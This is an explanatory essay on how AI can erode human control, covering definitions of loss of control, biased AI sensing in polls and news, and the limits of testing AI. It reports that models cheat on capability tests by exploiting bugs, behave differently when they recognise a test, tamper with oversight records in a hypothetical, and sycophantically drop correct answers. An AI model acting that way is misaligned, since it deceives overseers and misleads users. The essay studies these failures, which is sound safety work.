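# How AI Could Cause People to Lose Control: Sensing, Decisions, Capacity and Goals

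## What does it mean for people to be in control, and to lose it?

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The phrase now appears in law too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, noted in a review of the term that California's Senate Bill 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident, which developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) includes it among the "systemic" risks that companies have to assess and reduce.

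Control also has an older and wider sense from cybernetics, which goes back to Norbert Wiener's work of 1948 and studies how machines, living things and organisations use feedback to steer towards goals. In this sense, a farmer has control when she can decide to feed her family through the winter and then do it, whether or not AI is involved. AI affects this kind of control because people now use it to gather information, choose and act, and because other people's use of it changes the world they act in.

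### The definition

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of AI in these terms. It defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but "not a foregone conclusion", and then to reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. That someone may be a person, a company, a government or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians. Companies count because they behave as though they want things; the paper does not assume that they have minds.

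Physics makes some goals unattainable, such as travelling faster than light. But whether people can attain most of the goals they care about depends on who they are, what resources they have and when they live. Putting a person on the moon was unattainable for almost all of history but had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century.

The reliability condition rules out luck. Someone who wins the lottery gets what they wanted, but they had no control over winning. The remaining condition, that the goal is not a foregone conclusion, rules out things that would happen anyway. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever people do, so nobody controls the sunrise. Together, these two conditions leave only cases in which somebody's action makes the difference.

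Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide how reliably it must be met. An engineer may want a machine to run 95% of the time, while a traveller may ask only to arrive barring extraordinary circumstances. This is sensible, but it means that two people can agree on every fact about a failure and still disagree about whether anyone lost control, because they expected different levels of reliability.

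The paper defines control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it, and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. Someone is in control in general if every pair they choose returns "yes". A further difficulty is that this test, taken alone, can count people as in control when they have given up their more ambitious goals. For example, a town that used to run its own hospital, and now aims only to keep a bus running to the hospital in the next town, may get a "yes" for every goal it still has.

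The second version of the test detects this loss by holding the goal *g* fixed and checking whether any system *s* available to the town would return "yes". For the goal of a local hospital, the town once had such a system but no longer does. A claim that people have lost control is therefore clearest when it names both the people and the goal.

### What control requires

Chin and colleagues derive four requirements from their definition, and a thermostat illustrates most of them. Suppose the manager of an office building wants the rooms to stay within two degrees of 20°C. A sensor measures the temperature, and a simple rule compares the reading with the target and switches the heating on or off. Then the sensor measures again, and the new reading reflects whether the heating was on. This repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening is the control loop.

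Control depends on a working loop and on requisite variety, which means having responses that are varied and strong enough to counter whatever pushes the system off course. For example, a heater built for mild winters cannot hold 20°C in a blizzard.

Control first requires setting goals and changing them when circumstances change. The thermostat does neither, so it cannot decide that the building should close for the holidays. The manager decides that, so the manager is in control, using the thermostat as a tool.

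The fourth requirement applies only when the system contains parts with goals of their own. The authors' example is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time and at a reasonable cost. It uses trucks and drivers, and each driver also sets goals, runs a control loop and can fail at any step of it. Low sun may keep him from seeing the road (sensing). He may see a stationary object ahead but be too tired to steer away (decision). Or he may decide to brake and find that the brakes have failed (intervention).

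Good information does not guarantee a good decision, either. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that whoever regulates something needs a model of it, meaning some grasp of how it will respond. A driver who can read his speedometer but does not know how ice affects a truck's stopping distance lacks such a model.

The company's own loop is slower and less tidy. Managers might collect figures for years before making a single decision to expand into another country, and a decision to do nothing also counts as a turn of the loop. Much of what the company does concerns its drivers rather than the roads. It cannot steer for them, but it can set routes, pay bonuses for deliveries and punish theft to make their choices more likely to serve its purposes.

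Resetting goals also matters. If snow closes a road, the company may no longer be able to make its planned morning delivery by truck. It can send the goods another way, accept a delay, or cancel if the alternatives cost more than the job is worth. If it kept sending trucks to the closed road, it would fail even with sound vehicles and willing drivers.

Finally, the company needs its drivers to be aligned with it. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one endangers the other. Many pairs of goals are neither. A driver who wants to learn the guitar in the evenings presents no problem to the company, because doing so neither helps nor endangers the company's goals. Colleagues at the same level can also have misaligned goals, even when each goal serves the company, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff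 to raise output.

These requirements can conflict. A company that dictates every turn controls its drivers closely, but it can't benefit from a driver's knowledge of a way around a closed road. People may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep control at a higher level. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd, who can move a flock with a dog's help without directing each sheep.

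### Whose control, and of which goal?

Now suppose that a driver steals the truck and everything in it. He is in control, because he set a goal he could achieve, watched the road, drove well and reached it. The company is not in control, at least of delivering those parcels, even though nothing in the truck broke and the driver made no mistake in pursuing his own goal. Whether anyone was in control here depends on who is meant and what they wanted.

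One person's goals can also conflict with each other. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels. At the bottom are operational goals, which are procedural and easy to check, such as loading a truck. Above them are tactical goals, and then strategic goals, which are long-term, so it may take years to find out that one was a mistake. At the top are ideals, which supply the reasons for all the other goals. A goal's level depends on whose perspective we take. Hiring a driver is routine for the company, but taking the job may be one of the driver's bigger decisions that year. The level also changes with circumstances. Finding food is an errand in normal times but a strategic goal in a famine.

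People often protect a higher goal by giving up a lower one. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can change route. If that fails, she can book a later flight, and if a storm has hit her destination, she can cancel the trip and stay safe. If she refuses to leave her planned route, she may lose the whole holiday. People can also reach every lower goal and still lose the higher one. Researchers may drift from trying to publish good work to trying to publish a lot of it, and succeed completely at the second aim. Chin and colleagues connect this kind of drift with psychology's trouble reproducing its results.

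### Definitions that concern the AI itself

Most policy definitions are narrower, because they concern people's control of an AI system and not of whatever else they care about. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025), describes risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which one or more general-purpose AI systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

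These two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose that engineers lose the ability to shut down a model on Monday and recover it on Thursday. This counts as a loss of control under the Code's definition, but under the Safety Report's it counts only if the recovery was extremely expensive. Stix and colleagues drew the same contrast between the Code and the report's 2025 edition, which described loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it. They also found no agreed definition in the wider literature. Some authors reserve the term for machines more intelligent than humans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

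The narrow definition, which covers only the AI's behaviour, is more practical for a legal duty that falls on the maker of a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess under the Code: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company can test whether its model resists being shut down, but it can hardly test whether every school or hospital that uses the model will still be able to reach its goals.

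But a narrow definition misses cases in which people lose control and no AI gains any. For example, a court wants to decide cases on genuine evidence. Generative AI has made evidence easy to fake, but checking it still takes a lot of work. If fakes arrive faster than anyone can examine them, judges must either wait or rule on evidence they cannot trust, and in both cases the court loses control of its goal. The AI systems that made the fakes did what their users asked, and the users could have switched them off at any time, so under the Code's wording nobody has lost control of a model. Chin and colleagues describe this as a pressure that courts now face, not a collapse that has already happened, but fakes could outpace checking without any further advance in AI.

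### Active and passive loss

Much of the literature uses the distinction that the 2025 International AI Safety Report draws between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because they have come to trust the system's decisions or because competitors who check less are moving faster.

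Suppose the delivery company gives its route planning to an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. If the agent alters the records that managers use to check its work, the loss of control is active. The loss is passive if the records are accurate but the managers stopped opening them a year ago because the plans had always been good. In both cases the managers don't know where their trucks are going, but the remedies differ. The company needs a safer agent, or logs that the agent cannot access, to deal with altered records. If the managers have stopped reading the records, it needs managers with the time and motive to read them. A better-behaved agent would not help with that, and might even make the neglect worse.

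The two can occur together, since an agent that tampers with records will go undetected for longer in an office where nobody reads them. Some cases fit neither description well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which is neither neglect by the people nor, at the outset, subversion by the system. The court swamped with fakes falls outside the distinction altogether, because its judges are still doing their work and no AI is undermining anyone's supervision of it. Active and passive loss are both ways of losing control *of an AI*. The wider definition includes them, as failures of alignment and of the control loop, along with much else.

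### Does the wide definition cover too much?

One objection to this account is that it makes every malfunction a loss of control. Chin and colleagues do not really deny this, since they call such losses commonplace and include missed trains and damaged goods among their examples. A term that covers both a missed train and the end of human government may not help people decide which losses to worry about.

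The worry extends beyond their definition. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that loss of control already covers a "very wide spectrum", and the paper adds that a chatbot getting round one of its own safeguards is technically an instance. Stix and colleagues fear "crying wolf", because officials who hear the term too often for events that fall short of it may come to dismiss the danger as speculative. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition because it is narrow, arguing that catastrophic cases need a different kind of response and a different urgency.

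Chin and colleagues answer that a loss of control at a lower level need not reach the goals above it. If one truck skids off the road, its driver has lost control of the truck, but the company can send another and still deliver the parcels. If an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company loses control of its deliveries too. In their longer example, the *Titanic*, the crew would probably still have reached New York if the iceberg had opened only four of the ship's watertight compartments. It opened five, and the ship sank. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have gotten the passengers to America alive, though late and cold.

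This answer is good but incomplete. Someone has nearly always lost some control, so it is more useful to examine how far up the loss travelled and what stopped it than whether it occurred. The answer also distinguishes malfunction from loss of control. The company with a spare truck keeps control of its deliveries despite a malfunction, while the company with the thieving driver loses control of a delivery even though its equipment works perfectly. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow their method from safety-critical systems engineering, make a similar point about AI systems, which can operate exactly as their makers trained them and still create hazards because of how the parts interact.

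The answer gives no way to tell beforehand which losses will escalate. Naval architects can calculate how many flooded compartments a hull will survive, but nobody has such a number for a court system or a power company that has come to depend on AI. Stix and colleagues try to fill part of this gap by grading losses by their severity and how hard they are to stop. Without some such grading, the objection remains fairly strong, at least for a government that has to decide which incidents deserve an emergency response. For someone who wants to know how people come to fail at what they are trying to do, the breadth is mostly an advantage, because small and large failures often have the same causes.

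### Were complex societies ever under control?

A more radical objection is that humans never had control. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for this argument, and they discuss at more length the social theorists Watson and Brezovec (2025), who call control a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec argue that a political system or a public debate reproduces itself by its own internal logic. Outsiders cannot command it, but they can disturb it, and they can learn to intervene in ways that suit how it already works, which the theorists call "attunement".

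The reply is that this is still control. People who observe how a system behaves, shape its conditions and watch what happens next are running a control loop, and if they reliably get what they wanted, they are in control by the definition above. The delivery company gets its parcels delivered without directing its drivers' every movement. Chin and colleagues add that if we say nobody ever has control, we have no way to distinguish a government that can steer an economy somewhat from one that cannot steer it at all.

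That seems right for companies and for most governments. It is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, which has no central authority and no agreed list of goals. The best example offered is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer has been gradually recovering. So a control loop can work even at that scale. But one success on a well-defined problem does not show that humanity steers its economy or its culture in the same way. Theories of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over human work, are about these larger and vaguer things. To answer the sceptics, anyone who blames AI for a loss of control has to show that the people affected could reach the goal before the AI arrived.

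## How can AI distort what people know about the world?

A control loop begins with sensing, so people with bad information can reason well, act competently and still miss their goal. AI can worsen their information through replacement, selection or contamination. With replacement, people replace a working source with an AI system that works less well, as when a campaign buys a simulated poll instead of a real one. With selection, an AI system chooses which reports reach people. With contamination, AI-generated material gets into sources that everyone uses, so it affects even people who never use AI.

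The pattern of the errors matters as much as their size. Suppose the sensor in the thermostat that holds an office at 20°C jitters by a degree either way. This error is random. The readings disagree with each other, which reveals the fault, and averaging a few of them removes most of the error. If the sensor reports the temperature from an hour ago, the error is delayed, and the room swings between too hot and too cold until somebody notices. If the sensor always reads two degrees high, the error is biased. The thermostat then holds the room at 18°C while its log shows a steady 20°C, so the manager needs outside evidence to discover the error, such as a second thermometer or staff wearing coats at work.

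More data doesn't remove a bias that all the readings share. If *n* independent readings share a bias *b* and each has variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Extra readings shrink only the second term.

A biased data source can also hide the harm it causes. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that reviews its routes using data from its timetable app and cuts the ones that seem little used. Elderly passengers, who seldom use the app, lose their bus. Because they hardly appeared in the data before, the next year's data will barely show that they have stopped riding.

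### One hundred thousand faces

Suppose police use live face recognition, which compares faces on camera with a watchlist, to scan 100,000 people in a railway station. Twenty of those people are wanted. The system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 85% of the alerts are wrong. A seller could still truthfully advertise that the system clears 99.9% of people who aren't wanted.

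The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. With 200 in the station, the same system would give 180 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 64% would be correct. With two, fewer than 2% would be. A figure from one trial is therefore a poor guide to how far officers should trust an alert somewhere else, even if they use the same cameras and software.

Whether this is a loss of knowledge depends on how officers treat an alert. A person stopped at random would have a one in 5,000 chance of being wanted. An alert raises that to about one in seven, so officers learn a lot if they treat it as a reason to look further, but are misled if they treat it as an identification. They would most naturally check an alert by comparing the person's face with the photograph, but this is a weak test because the system picked the person for looking like the photograph.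 Documents, or proof that the person was somewhere else at the time, would be better evidence.

These checks sometimes fail. Chin and colleagues cite documented wrongful arrests that followed from inaccurate live face recognition, and note that some authorities have halted its use. A list of arrests isn't enough to calculate an error rate, which also requires the number of people scanned and the number of alerts. An average error rate can also hide a bias. If all 100 false alerts in the example fell on one tenth of the crowd, the officers would still see 118 alerts, but each person in that tenth would face a 1% chance of a false alert on every trip, while everyone else would face none.

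### Polls without people

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also stand in for the people who answer opinion polls. In "silicon sampling", a company prompts a model to answer as hundreds of invented people, such as a 45-year-old nurse or a retired farmer, and adds up the answers. *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling* (Weatherby and Recht, 2026) begins with a story by the news site Axios on maternal health policy, which cited findings that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses. The figures came from a simulation. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that Axios later updated the story to note that Aaru, the company behind the figures, is an AI simulation research firm.

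A simulated poll is like a thermostat that estimates an office's temperature from how warm it usually is in October, without measuring the room. The thermostat could be right for weeks, and the poll can match public opinion as long as opinion stays roughly where it was when people wrote the model's training text. If a scandal breaks, the simulation can't reflect it unless someone adds new data. Its results therefore lag behind changes in opinion, and they are also biased wherever the training text misrepresents a group.

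Some evidence supports the method. The research notes *AI-generated survey data* describe a simulation that closely matched the overall vote in a large survey of the 2020 US election and gave nearly the same result each time it ran. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model trained on text from after the election has already been exposed to the result. The same notes report that simulated Democrats and Republicans chose their own party's candidate 99.96% and 99.22% of the time. Real partisans cross over more often. A simulation can therefore get the total right while misrepresenting the groups within it, and a campaign that wants to know which of its supporters are wavering needs accurate results for those groups.

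*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared answers from 18 models with those from a large survey of American voters. It found big differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording. More information may not fix this. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that when the survey firm Verasight gave its simulated respondents more data about voters and a newer model, predictions of the 2026 midterm vote improved, but predictions of Donald Trump's approval rating got worse and answers on immigration remained very inaccurate. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, though the academic comparison by Shor and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

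Simulated respondents are also cheap, which makes their bias harder to see because a company can use enough of them to make a poll look precise. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A company could simulate 100,000 respondents and report a margin of 0.3 points, but if the model leans five points towards one side, the estimate would still be off by five points.

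The best results come from simulations that start with real people. According to the same research notes, Park and colleagues interviewed participants for two hours each and gave a model the full transcripts. The simulated people scored 0.85 for matching participants' answers on a standard social survey, adjusted for how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Simulations built from demographic details alone scored 0.71. Because this method still requires interviewing people, it can get more out of sensing but can't replace it.

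Ordinary polling also has problems. *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) points to rising costs and more people not responding. A simulation slightly worse than a good poll might still be better than no poll. The danger is greatest when readers don't know whether they are looking at a poll or a simulation, as with the Axios story.

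### AI assistants and the news

People also use chatbots in place of newspapers and broadcasters. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news. That share is growing, while trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015.

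*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest international test of the answers people get when they ask AI assistants about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

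That 45% covers more than false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, which includes links that don't support a claim that may well be true. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. The raters worked for news organisations whose material the assistants were using, so they had both expertise and a stake in the results. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) describes a replication with similar results, which the Polish readership research body PBC presented in January 2026.

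Chatbots did better in a newer test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published that day. Four scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85%. Accuracy fell by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had no answer options to choose from. The researchers also expect worse results for less prominent outlets, because BBC pages are easy for search tools to find.

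Yet Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact at a time, while Forum AI checked whole answers for any false claim. If each answer makes ten independent claims, and each claim has a 96% chance of being right, about a third of answers will contain an error. A reader who needs one fact from an answer is therefore much less likely to be misinformed than one who relies on all of it.

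The errors also come in all three patterns. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that most answers were reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several models gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong year on others. A user could catch that error by asking repeatedly. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers also gave an out-of-date rate of support for asylum seekers, a more harmful delay because someone might use that rate to work out what they are owed.

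Bias towards the user is harder to catch. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave accurate answers about climate change, then abandoned them when users pushed back. Suzgun and colleagues found a related weakness when they included false premises in their questions. Models that had scored 88–96% dropped to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. This kind of error is especially harmful to someone who already holds a false belief, because asking again produces more agreement.

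Chatbots rarely signal any of this. The EBU and BBC found that assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. In separate BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

### What the filter leaves out

A selection of information can mislead people even when every item in it is true. Chin and colleagues give the example of a voter who wants representative information before an election but gets much of it from a personalised feed. The feed's recommender system ranks posts by what it predicts will hold the user's attention or match their interests, and systematically leaves out other things. This makes the voter's information biased almost by construction. The voter can check the posts that appear, but nothing prompts them to look for the missing ones.

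How much this changes what people believe is a separate question. A feed may show a conservative mostly conservative posts because the software ranks them first, or because she follows conservative friends and skips everything else. To separate these causes, researchers have to change the ranking for some users and compare them with users whose ranking stayed the same. Chin and colleagues also mention Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of a 2018 scandal over targeted political advertising. That case mainly shows that campaigns tried to exploit such data, and it is poor evidence that the targeting swung votes.

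Suzgun and colleagues measured this filtering more directly in six chatbots. They traced over 70% of errors to retrieval, meaning that the chatbot found the wrong source or failed to find a relevant one. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% correct answers against 89–91% for the other language services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details. A reader in Kanpur who asks about a local car crash may get an answer in fluent Hindi based on English-language sources.

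The six chatbots also drew on noticeably different sources for the same events. Such variety is healthy among newspapers, whose readers usually know which paper they have chosen and roughly how it leans, but chatbot users may not know how their chatbot's sources lean.

### Machines that answer surveys

AI can contaminate survey data even when researchers insist on real respondents. They may recruit respondents through an online panel, which pays people small sums to fill in questionnaires. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes such surveys while posing as a person. It passed the usual quality checks 99.8% of the time. These included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", tasks that a machine can do but most people can't, so completing one reveals that the respondent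 is a machine.

A small number of fake respondents can change who leads a close poll if they all favor the same side. Suppose 1,500 people answer a poll and split 765 to 735, a lead of two points. If 31 fake respondents, about 2% of the sample, get past the poll's checks and all back the trailing candidate, that candidate takes the lead. If the same 31 split almost evenly, the lead barely moves. Euronews' *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling* (2025) quotes Westwood's warning that such agents can be "trivially programmed to systematically bias online survey outcomes".

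Westwood showed that this can be done, but other researchers dispute how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that his paper and two later ones overstate their case and conflate distinct risks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. Another study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, concluded that chatbots are not yet infiltrating survey data. Two of its authors work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company. But Natalia Pinzón, an outside specialist, called the analysis rigorous.

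Pinzón also sees a broader problem in coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey fraud, in which people swap advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Many of the suspected bots were people abroad who knew little English and wanted the survey payment.

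On this evidence, surveys look vulnerable to contamination by AI agents, but few people have exploited this so far. People already commit survey fraud for money, which is a reason to expect more contamination, because an agent that passes the checks would let them fill in far more surveys. Verasight notes in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people. If so, even fraudsters who want only the fee and have no political aim would bias the results rather than just add noise.

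### Synthetic news and propaganda

Newspapers also publish AI-generated text. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, mostly without disclosure and most often in smaller local papers. These articles may be accurate, but two papers that use the same model may make the same mistake. A reader who finds the same claim in both will normally count that as confirmation.

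Deliberate fakes have attracted more fear, but at least one test gave a reassuring result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Pro-Kremlin sites publish such stories in bulk, and at least one has increased its output as propagandists turned to generative AI. Even so, NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The test examined what chatbots repeat, so it doesn't show whether fakes on social media change votes. To find that out, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who didn't, because a fake can reach a large audience without changing anybody's mind.

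Results for pictures are less settled. In another analysis, the charity Full Fact found that chatbots gave false information about wars and AI-generated images. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims.

### Better sensors and second sources

AI has also improved sensing in many areas. Chin and colleagues report that it has improved the detection of illegal logging, of tumours in medical images and of machines that are about to break down. This is probably partly because people can check the results by visiting the forest, examining the tissue or opening the machine, so a biased system's errors eventually conflict with evidence from outside the loop. There may never be a comparable way to check a poll about immigration policy.

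AI can also help people learn what the public thinks, as long as it draws on what real people say. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) had a language model read social media posts from real accounts before the 2020 US election and estimate each user's background and voting behaviour. Its labels tended to agree with those of human raters. They then used statistical methods to adjust for how social media users differ from voters overall. The results are still affected by gaps in who posts online, but they can reflect new opinions.

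The strongest defence for surveys is an older method, the probability sample. Researchers draw names or addresses from a list that covers the population and invite only those people, so a fraudster can't simply enrol a thousand fake respondents. But this is slow and expensive, and many of those invited never reply. It also doesn't stop a genuine respondent from pasting the questions into a chatbot.

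Provenance marking labels a picture or recording with the device or program that made it and any later edits. This can help a photographer prove that a picture is genuine. It does much less to expose a liar, who can leave the label off, and a missing label means little while most genuine pictures also lack one. A real photograph with a false caption would also pass a provenance check.

The remaining remedy is to check a second source, as the thermostat's owner did. This works only if the second source doesn't share the first one's errors, so asking another chatbot is a weak check when both may have drawn on the same page. Evidence that people have already vetted is better. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models were poor at predicting professional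 fact-checkers' verdicts, but curated evidence improved their performance.

But AI assistants may be drawing readers away from the organisations that produce that evidence. The EBU and BBC cite the *Financial Times*, which has seen a 25–30% fall in readers arriving through search. If such losses close newsrooms, people will have fewer independent sources to check chatbots against, and chatbots will have less reporting to draw on.

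## Can people still see what AI systems are doing?

People need to sense the state of their tools as well as the world around them. The office manager needs to know how cold the rooms are and whether the heater works. AI developers learn about their systems mainly by testing them before release. Once a system is running, they can log its actions and monitor it, which means having people or other AI systems check those actions for signs of trouble. Customers and governments have few ways of their own to observe these systems, so they mostly know what developers tell them.

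### When the tasks are too easy

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability with the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It is not the length of time a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

To find it, METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

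*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon *h* is hard to estimate when it is much longer than the tasks in the test. Suppose *k* is 1 and the test includes ten eight-hour tasks. A model with a horizon of 50 hours would complete 8.6 of them on average, and a model with a horizon of 200 hours would complete 9.6. The fourfold difference in horizon changes the average result by only one task, and chance can easily produce a larger difference. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

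METR (2026) ran into another problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task ruled out. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

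Someone who wants to delegate work to the model can treat 11.3 hours as a rough guide, because a task completed by cheating usually isn't the task they wanted done. That figure is less useful to someone who worries about what the model could do if it tried. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it without cheating, and scoring the attempt as a success or a failure doesn't show which. Excluding those attempts doesn't help much either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

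METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable stopgap, but the scores came from the company being assessed, and a trend is a poor way to notice the first model that departs from it.

Safety tests can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models scored at or near the maximum. High scores are good news about those particular attacks, but they make it hard to tell whether the next model is safer. OpenAI has built harder tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. These distinguish better between models, but they don't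 measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### When the model recognises the test

AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Similarly, a driver who slows down for speed cameras can have a clean record and still speed on other roads. More tests of the same kind don't remove this bias, because the model can recognise those too.

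In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A single run can't show how quickly awareness grows in general, but developers continue to report it in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words.

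Researchers use interpretability methods, which examine the activity inside a model, to find awareness that the model doesn't express. The notes *Evaluation Awareness* summarise Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Internal activity suggested awareness in 6.8% of the model's turns. The model also mentioned it in only 0.3% of turns, so someone who read only the text would have missed more than 95% of those cases. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Anthropic judged the overall rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

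Awareness of being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while most other results barely changed. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real users. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in the post *Claude Opus 4.6* that finding out which explanation is right should not be very difficult.

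Even a small amount of test-dependent behaviour can weaken the evidence from a clean test result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious tendency to sabotage its work, and that its tests would catch this tendency 80% of the time. If the tests show no sign of it, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the model recognises most of the tests and behaves well in them, they might catch the tendency only 20% of the time, and the same result would lower the chance only to about 8%. The developer may not know which detection rate applies.

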